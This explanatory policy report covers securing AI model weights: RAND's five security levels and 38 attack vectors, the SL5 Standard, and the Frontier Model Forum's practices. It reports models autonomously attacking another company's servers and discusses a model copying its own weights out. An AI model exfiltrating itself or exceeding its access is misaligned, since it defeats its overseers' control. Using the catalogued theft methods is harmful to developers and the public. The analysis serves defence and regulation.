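# Security of AI model weights as a regulatory requirement

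## What model weights are and what securing them involves

Model weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of an architecture, which sets the form and order of the calculations, and weights, which supply the values used in them. Before training, the weights are close to random. Training software feeds the model huge quantities of text, measures how far each prediction is from the text that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer stores the trained weights in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

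The weights file is small by the standards of a data centre. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, put some leading models at a terabyte or more and expected them to grow. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could use a smaller version, because models still perform decently after each weight is rounded to four bits. That shrinks the same file to 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In models built from many specialised sub-networks, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory.

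### Why a thief needs only the file

Training is the expensive part. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites hundreds of millions of dollars for closed models. That money and the training text go into setting the values of the weights, and neither is needed to run the finished model. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs two other things, computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Many engineers have to know the architecture anyway, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

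The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copy. Open-weight models, which the public can download, fall outside the subject because RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a file that is already public.

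Weights are easier to guard than most of a company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can secure in one place, and their large size makes them harder to steal. In RAND's example, if a server's owner caps its output at 400 kilobytes an hour, transferring one terabyte out would take about 285 years.

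### Where the copies are

A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights or shares them only under contract. Even these weights exist in many copies, which makes them much harder to protect than a single file. They first exist on the training cluster, spread over the memory of thousands of linked chips. Hardware fails often at that scale, so the training software regularly saves the full set of weights to storage. Each of these snapshots, or checkpoints, can run as a model, and late ones are nearly as capable as the final version. Backups duplicate the checkpoints, often at a second site.

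After training, researchers take copies to fine-tune the model, test it and study its internals. RAND notes that a company can end up with several untracked copies when someone moves the weights to another server to work on them. Deployment adds more copies, first for the company's own staff and then for the public, who send requests through an interface that returns answers without giving access to the weights. One group of chips can serve only so many users, so the developer loads the same weights onto many groups in several regions. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that training tends to run on uniform, tightly controlled clusters, while serving users spreads the weights over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant locations.

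Much of this hardware belongs to cloud partners. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can often work through the public interface, but deeper tests may require the weights themselves or access to the developer's internal network. Copies also sit at customer sites, where a deployer such as a bank or a ministry runs the model on its own machines. These copies contain the same weights as those in the developer's best-guarded building, so an attacker needs only one poorly secured copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate method of attack. A registry of every device and location that holds the weights is therefore a sensible place to start, since a company cannot protect a copy it has lost track of.

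### Four routes of loss

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights from the systems meant to hold them. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, but they can be grouped into a few routes when deciding who has to do what.

The familiar threat to model weights is an outside attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password, exploits software that nobody has updated, or uses a "zero-day", a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND, and the most capable states have many. Insiders already have access. They may act because of a grudge, a bribe or blackmail, or a rival may have sent them to apply for the job. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, from government, the security industry and AI companies, broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

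An attacker can bypass both the firewall and the staff by going through a supplier. A cloud host, a chip maker, a contractor or the volunteers who maintain a free software library can each let an attacker in, knowingly or not. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation contractor.

The newest route for theft is the model itself. Companies now run models as agents that hold passwords and execute commands, sometimes on the same infrastructure that stores their weights. RAND's 2024 list has no entry for a model acting on its own. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank what the field should do, and the study of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the model-sharing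 platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The models attacked another company's servers, but a model that can escape a test environment and break in elsewhere has much of the skill it would need to steal its own weights.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, while RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance because the most capable hacking groups typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

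### Distillation is a different problem

News reports often use "stealing a model" to mean either taking its weights or distilling it. In distillation, the copier uses ordinary access to send a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a different model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes this process as capturing outputs and reasoning. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned of large-scale distillation by six China-based companies, whose targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

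In distillation, the copier trains other weights to imitate some of the original model's behaviour, and has to pay for the chips and the training run. Securing the weight file doesn't prevent this, because the original weights never move. The useful defences are limits on queries per account and software that detects suspicious patterns across many accounts. Model extraction is a borderline case, in which an attacker uses queries to work out the actual values of the weights. RAND lists it beside distillation among the attacks specific to AI. Still, a legal duty that covers only storage, access and copying would do almost nothing to prevent distillation.

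### The basic controls

Encryption at rest scrambles the stored file so that it is useless without a key, which is a short secret number. It protects the weights if a burglar steals a disk, a hacker copies a backup or a cloud technician takes a failed drive. Encryption in transit protects weights from anyone tapping the line between data centres. RAND includes both in even the lowest of its five security levels. Neither protects against a person who has the key. The weights are also normally unencrypted in memory whenever the model runs, because the chips can only calculate with unscrambled numbers.

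The key that decrypts the weights needs better protection than the encrypted file. A company can hold it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and never outputs it. An intruder who takes over an ordinary server then can't copy the key, but can still use the server to send requests to the module. Experts told RAND that, even with such arrangements, certain staff in operations or legal departments often have emergency "break glass" access to every key.

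Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their task requires. It reduces the number of insiders who could steal the weights, limits what an outsider can reach with one stolen password, and applies equally to an AI agent with its own login. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

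Two-person approval stops anyone from taking a sensitive action alone, such as copying the full weights or changing the code that handles them. It blocks a lone insider or an outsider who has hijacked one account. Two colluding employees or an attacker who controls two accounts can still defeat it, which is why RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for code changes in its more demanding setups. The rule protects against the model itself only if the second approver is a human, or at least not another copy of the same model.

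Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are unencrypted in memory. The model runs in a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The weights are decrypted only inside this area, and only the model's answers leave it. This is the main technical defence against the supplier route, since it shuts out the cloud host's administrators. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on its importance in 2024, but the versions for AI chips were immature and offered no protection against physical attack. It was still work to be done in 2026, when Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance.

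Attestation lets a developer trust such a machine remotely. The hardware produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, and the developer's key server releases the key only if the statement matches an approved version. The server therefore withholds the key if a supplier, customer or intruder has altered the software or added code. Attestation depends on the chip maker, whose own secret key backs each signature.

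Logs record who accessed the weights, when and how. They do not block access by themselves, but they deter insiders who know about them. They also shorten the time a thief or a misbehaving model can work unnoticed, provided that someone reads the logs and they cannot be edited. Logging may be the most useful control for a regulator because it leaves evidence that an outsider can check later.

### Whether commercial incentives suffice

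AI companies have a commercial interest in protecting their weights. *CloakLM* observes that for many of them the trained model is the entire product, and a competitor who obtained it could serve it at negligible marginal cost. Few firms in any industry have so much of their value in one file, so anyone arguing for a legal duty to secure weights has to explain why self-interest is not enough.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that companies have a commercial motive to secure their models but gives two reasons why it is not enough. The first is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a security failure. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not change. The second is that a developer that spends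 heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. Bengio and colleagues also find that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create.

If this reasoning is right, companies should protect themselves well against ordinary criminals and commercial rivals, but less well against states. The little evidence available is consistent with this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, enough to stop crime syndicates but not government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below the third level. However, the ratings come from two unnamed people, and weak incentives are only one possible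 explanation for them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and private firms lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. A legal duty would not supply the missing technology or intelligence. Nevo's own proposal is mostly for public research and secure government-owned facilities, and it leaves open whether companies should later have to adopt the results.

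This literature also comes from a small group of people. Sella Nevo wrote or co-wrote the RAND study, the *Sprint* essay and the two 2026 papers, on priorities and on algorithmic insights. Several employees of Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. These ties are a reason for care with claims about how much security is enough, though they don't refute the argument about who bears the harm, which is ordinary economics.

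The objections to a legal duty to secure weights concern cost and rigidity. RAND expects its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and warns that an overly prescriptive framework can make an organisation focus on a fixed list instead of its own needs. A statute that named today's measures could hold companies to them after better ones arrived. The cost would be hardest for small firms to bear. RAND's third security level calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger, which means 50 people at a company of 1,000 but 24 at a company of 40, more than half the staff.

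A legislature could answer the first objection by naming the attackers that a company must be able to stop and letting the company choose its measures. But RAND also points out that an organisation can follow every instruction in a flexible framework and still be insecure. The legislature could answer the second objection by limiting the duty to developers of the most capable models, although a small firm may build one of those too.

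## RAND's five security levels

A law that requires companies to be able to stop certain kinds of attackers needs an agreed way to describe them. RAND proposed one in a May 2024 study. AI companies have since referred to it in their policies, and the EU's Code of Practice refers to it too.

RAND sorts attackers by their resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against each class, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers and everyone below them. To connect the two scales, RAND listed the ways of stealing weights and asked experts which attackers could use them.

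### The 38 attack vectors

RAND defines an attack vector as any method that brings a thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other methods to steal them. RAND listed a method if it found evidence of successful use in the real world. It also listed methods that several experts knew from secret operations, and some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely.

| Category | Attack vectors |
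|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting flaws that already have a fix; exploiting reported flaws without a full fix; finding individual zero-days; having zero-days at scale |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; widening access already gained |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access-control code; obtaining secrets that a protocol relies on |
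| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong configuration; less secure copies; less secure ways of logging in |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks (3) | Digital access to isolated networks; side channels; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
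| Physical access (7) | Reaching sensitive systems directly; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code and infrastructure; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approved |

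A side channel is a by-product of computing, such as timing or radio emissions, that an attacker can use to work out what a machine is processing. Many of the listed attacks are simpler. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

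Each category of attack is a different way to reach the weights, and RAND stresses that investing in security against one doesn't make up for gaps in another. Excellent software security, for example, doesn't stop a bribed technician from walking out with a drive.

### The five classes of attacker

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
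| OC1 | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
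| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's examples are only illustrations, and its definitions take precedence over them. The same state can therefore appear in two classes, since its agencies may run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones.

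OC3 covers attackers with little in common, such as a disgruntled engineer and a ransomware gang. RAND acknowledges that the measures against them only partly overlap, but grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. A company that defends against hackers but not against its own staff has therefore done only part of the work for SL3.

RAND also assumes that the attacking state is foreign and trying to stay hidden. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its power domestically.

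### How RAND matched attacks to attackers

RAND scored the feasibility of each pairing of attacker class and attack vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. It accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it applies to the most capable members of the class.

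The experts first gave estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND discarded opinions that contradicted the historical record, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something its members had already done.

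RAND places a defence against a given attack in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that attack. If criminal syndicates can't plausibly carry out the attack but state agencies can, the defence first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND suspects that many companies have never considered them.

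The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, supply-chain attacks and physical intrusion. They disagreed most about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. RAND suspects that it underestimates the most capable attackers, because most state operations never become public and the best attackers have methods nobody else knows.

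A score also describes a single attempt, so if fifty groups of the same class try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. The scores assume a victim with only SL1 protection, so they show which attacks a company has to worry about but don't measure how well the recommended defences work.

### What each level requires

For every level RAND describes a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum. The lists are cumulative.

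**SL1** should stop amateurs. A company can reach it by using good commercial products properly, with multifactor login, fairly prompt software updates, an access log and a reputable cloud provider's data centre. RAND advises against home-made security tools at this level because they are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. These measures are cheap and quick to adopt, but they reliably stop only the least capable attackers.

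**SL2** should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Staff keep the weights only on servers, hold the encryption keys in a key management system and log in with physical security keys. The company monitors copies of the weights across its network, pays for outside security reviews and rewards people who report flaws. Few of these measures are specific to AI, and the effort goes into applying them everywhere. Moving the copies onto a few monitored systems matters most for reaching higher levels, because many stronger controls depend on it. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

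**SL3** adds protection against insiders and crime syndicates. The company must assume that the attacker already has an advantage, such as a staff login, a zero-day or a better knowledge of the system than its designers have. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company plants decoy systems to catch intruders and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems using inside knowledge. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Researchers lose free access to the files, and the company must examine its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

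**SL4** should stop most standard state operations. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so the essential protections must be built into specialised devices. The benchmark includes isolated storage, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, investor vetting and four independent layers of security. Meeting it may mean rearranging data centres, and it reduces productivity and convenience far more than SL3 does. Part of the delay in reaching SL4 was outside the companies' control, because confidential computing was still immature. The experts disagreed strongly about the output cap. Some thought it was incredibly useful and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it was both useless and crippling.

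**SL5** is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use, and supervising everyone who comes near them. The company would buy only from extremely reliable suppliers or make components itself, and would apply protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence. Nobody could recover a lost key, and engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. The number of independent security layers would rise to eight. Companies would probably need help from the national security community to do all this.

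RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending on the next. It makes an exception for companies that must move up several levels within a few years, because some measures at the highest levels take years to put in place.

### Completing the list does not prove the level

The levels are defined by outcomes, so a system is at SL3 if it can likely thwart OC3 attackers, whatever measures it uses. The benchmark is an informed guess about which measures that takes. A company could implement every measure in the benchmark and still fall short because a researcher forgot a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. It could also lack several of those measures and reach the same protection by other means.

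The benchmark for each level is a guess based on expert judgment. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who know the systems well but also have an interest in what counts as adequate. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only on minor details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5, and some held that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker.

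RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. It says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's lists of security measures are more useful for showing that a company falls short of a level than for proving that it meets one. If a company consistently misses the measures for SL3 and has nothing equivalent in their place, it is probably not at SL3. This is awkward for regulators because an inspector can check a list in a few weeks, but can test whether the measures prevent theft only by having skilled people try to steal the weights. Even if the testers fail, that is little evidence that more capable attackers would fail too.

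### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of its standard, version 0.1. The Task Force wants to ensure that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies can put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

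That aim explains the choice of contents. The draft concentrates on things a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. It takes the form of an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it sets out only what a company must add or change. The controls fall into ten of the catalogue's families:

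- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- system and services acquisition
- supply chain risk management
- system and communications protection
- system and information integrity

Thiergart and colleagues cover more than RAND, which dealt only with theft of the weights. They also want to protect research code, training inputs and model outputs, and to prevent sabotage. They count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Much of the defence against states would also help against this threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it.

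The design starts from a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the systems that handle the weights directly and run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave stays within one building, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one is faulty or compromised.

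AI chips would have to protect the model even from the computer they are plugged into. Data would arrive encrypted, be decrypted only inside the chip, and be encrypted again before it left. Each chip would need its own identity, secure key storage, attestation, encrypted connections to its neighbours and protection against physical tampering. Current products do not meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial designs generally do not cover physical attacks. Existing designs also lack a defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to get data out. Chip makers need years to add such features, so an AI company has to press for them while the next chips are still being designed.

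The buildings would be built to parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. They would have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, shielding against radio emissions, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the protected area unescorted, and they would have to enter in pairs.

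A weakness of version 0.1 as a basis for law is that the company vets its own staff, whereas in intelligence work the government clears them. The company's chief security officer or site security manager also accredits the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against such attackers. They are also unsure whether a long-distance link can be secured against the most capable states. If it can't, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites, because data would have to move between them on drives.

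### Ideas are harder to contain than a file

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five security levels for insights, which a company applies in addition to its weight security. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

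Many ideas lack the protection that size gives to weights. The attention mechanism central to modern language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their 20 experts rated human routes, such as careless talk by employees, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

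The main defence against the theft of ideas is to divide knowledge so that fewer people know a whole technique. At the top levels this could restrict travel, remote work and ordinary conversation between researchers, so it burdens daily work more than protecting weights does. A stolen idea is also less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it. But a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

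### Can any file in use be kept from a top state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that SL5 is meaningful, claiming that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Past breaches lend this view some support. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security.

RAND believes that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A public chatbot needs an internet connection, and its weights must be in the memory of the machines that answer users. RAND therefore exempts production use from its isolated-network requirement and calls for research into secure devices that could serve a model without exposing it.

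Thiergart and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using as their main example a company close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more when used inside the company than when serving customers. Such a model can live on an isolated network. RAND's list includes ways into isolated networks, but a spy who gets in still has to move terabytes out through a low-bandwidth link or carry a drive past the guards. The attack then depends heavily on insiders, and private vetting is one of the parts of their draft that Thiergart and colleagues trust least.

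The objection therefore holds for a model sold to the public, at least with the technology RAND assessed in 2024. A law that required SL5 for such a model would in effect ban the service. Whether the objection holds for an isolated model is unsettled. It is also a weak objection to requiring the lower levels, because even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, and a company that only such an operation could rob is much safer than one that any competent gang could break into.

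### When attackers can use AI

RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money. These were reasonable proxies for skill in 2024, when a difficult intrusion needed skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since produced evidence that these resources are becoming a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6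 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage.

On RAND's scale, $168 is about a sixth of an amateur's budget, but the comparison has limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI did not rate the network on RAND's scale, and an attacker who breaks into a company still has to get terabytes of data out. The $168 also excludes the cost of creating the model.

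An attacker would still need a capable model without working safeguards. They could steal the weights of one, so each theft could help with the next, or wait for open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. If that lag held, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be free to download by about the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

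Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get. They were largely using cheap open models or illegally resold access. A week later, on the day AISI published its results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two statements are compatible if the finding describes attacks already seen and the warning describes those to come.

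The leading models have limits too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category. This suggests that a cheap AI attacker is still somewhat less capable than the best state teams, although the tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

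AI also helps with some of RAND's attack vectors much more than others. A model can search for flaws and try passwords, but it can't by itself carry out an armed break-in or open a data centre door. This weakens the scale's assumption that attackers can be placed in a single ranking, where each class can do everything the classes below it can. An amateur with a strong model might match a crime syndicate at hacking but have none of its ability to bribe or threaten staff. A company facing many such attackers would need the digital defences of SL3 or SL4 before it needed the physical security of those levels.

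The classes can still apply to attackers who use AI if "ten experienced professionals" means an operation as capable as ten professionals, whoever or whatever does the work. An amateur with AI then counts as a higher class for digital attacks. The examples beside each class go out of date, and so does the assumption that few attackers are in the upper classes.

The benchmarks go out of date as well. RAND scored feasibility as of 2024, and it assigns each defence to the lowest level whose attackers can plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. If AI makes an attack feasible for amateurs, the defence against it belongs at SL1, however expensive it is. Finding many zero-days is an obvious candidate for rescoring, because RAND treated access to large numbers of them as characteristic of state attackers and based the four layers of SL4 partly on that. A legal rule that refers to the levels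 would therefore have to specify which year's scores apply and who revises them.

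## The Frontier Model Forum's baseline practices

RAND chose its defences by first considering the attackers they would have to stop. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are the largest AI developers, published a much shorter list based on what those members already do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The same six were its members in June 2026, as its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers were not members.

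US tax law puts the Forum in the same category as trade associations. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board, according to its *Our mission* page. It has a policy against lobbying. Its tasks are to identify good practice, support research and help companies, governments and researchers exchange information, but not to inspect its members.

The Frontier Model Forum published *Foundational Security Practices* on 31 July 2024 as the first in a planned series of briefs. The Forum aimed to record consensus. It compiled the brief from material its members had already published and from conversations with their security experts, and included outside views "where possible". A list made this way is unlikely to include anything that one of the six members finds too expensive or would rather not discuss, but the industry can hardly call it unrealistic.

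### The six groups of recommendations

The brief opens with general security principles, several of which, such as least privilege and layered defences, are standard. The Forum recommends two-person approval, which it calls "quorum-based access", for security-critical tasks. Separation of duties goes further by splitting a job between teams, so that no single team can make a change that affects the whole system. Under "zero trust", the system gives no special treatment to connections from inside the company's network and keeps checking both the user and the device. The Forum also wants login methods that resist phishing, and passwords and keys that expire.

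The second group of practices aims to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Companies should review their systems before first use, after significant changes and periodically after that. They should also hire people to attack those systems, reward outsiders who report flaws, and install software fixes. The most useful practice in this group for protecting weights is the compromise assessment, a search for signs that an intruder is already inside. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the company may not otherwise notice the theft.

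The third group of practices covers deployment and distribution, and contains the brief's only two uses of the word "weights". The Forum recommends that companies encrypt stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256, a widely used cipher with a 256-bit key, and protect data in transit with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. It also recommends robust backups so that a company can recover from corruption, tampering or loss. Each backup is another copy to guard, but the Forum suggests no limit on their number.

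The fourth group deals with insiders. Companies should keep accurate records of who has access to what, log what staff do, look for unusual behaviour, label sensitive information and train employees to notice warning signs in colleagues.

The fifth practice, incident response, is that a company should have a tested plan for identifying a threat, telling the "appropriate stakeholders", assembling a team and restoring operations. This suits an attack that shuts systems down better than it suits theft of weights, which may not stop operations. After a theft, the company urgently needs to work out which model was stolen and warn whoever may have to deal with its misuse. The Forum does not say whether the stakeholders include a government.

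Finally, the Forum points companies to existing standards:

- **ISO 27001** is an international standard for managing information security, and outside bodies certify companies against it.
- **SOC 2** is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls. SOC 3 is a shorter version for the public.
- **SLSA**, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a scheme for showing that nobody tampered with software between its source code and the finished product.
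- **NIST SP 800-218A** is US government guidance on secure software development, adapted to generative AI.
- **The CIS Controls** are a prioritised list of basic defences.

The brief also mentions the EU's data protection law, GDPR, and the American health privacy law, HIPAA, although both exist to protect information about people. ISO 27001 and SOC 2, the two frameworks in the brief that involve an outside examination, let the company choose which systems the examiner looks at. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers its customer service platform but not the cluster that stores its checkpoints. Anyone who relies on such a certificate as evidence about the security of weights has to check its scope.

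### Weights in a distributor's hands

Two of the distribution items deserve more attention than the Forum gives them, because they deal with weights held outside the developer's premises. A developer often reaches customers through a distributor, typically a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Amazon and Microsoft both do this with other members' models, so the Forum's members include both developers and distributors.

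One of the Forum's baseline practices is for companies to monitor and enforce a licence that "extends the security controls into the distribution environment". For example, if the provider requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, the distributor must promise to do the same. To monitor the licence, the provider needs a way to see what the distributor is doing, such as a right to inspect, regular reports or access to logs. To enforce it, the provider needs a remedy, such as the right to withdraw the model. The Forum does not specify any of these terms.

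An encryption key can keep a thief who breaks into the distributor from using the file, but a licence binds only the companies that signed it. Damages may compensate the provider, but they don't bring the file back. The licence can still give the distributor a financial reason to protect a file whose loss would otherwise mainly harm someone else.

The other item is access controls that "clearly delineate the model provider and distributor roles". In practice, the provider's staff might be able to install a new version of the model, withdraw an old one and control the decryption keys. The distributor's staff could start and stop the machines, watch their load and replace broken parts, but couldn't open or copy the weights file. An attacker who hijacked a distributor's account could then interrupt the service but not take the weights. After a leak, clear roles also help investigators see which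 company's accounts could have made the copy.

This separation depends on the technology that enforces it. Without confidential computing, which the Forum didn't include in its baseline practices, someone who administers a machine can usually read its memory, regardless of the role the access policy assigns them.

### What an outside auditor could check

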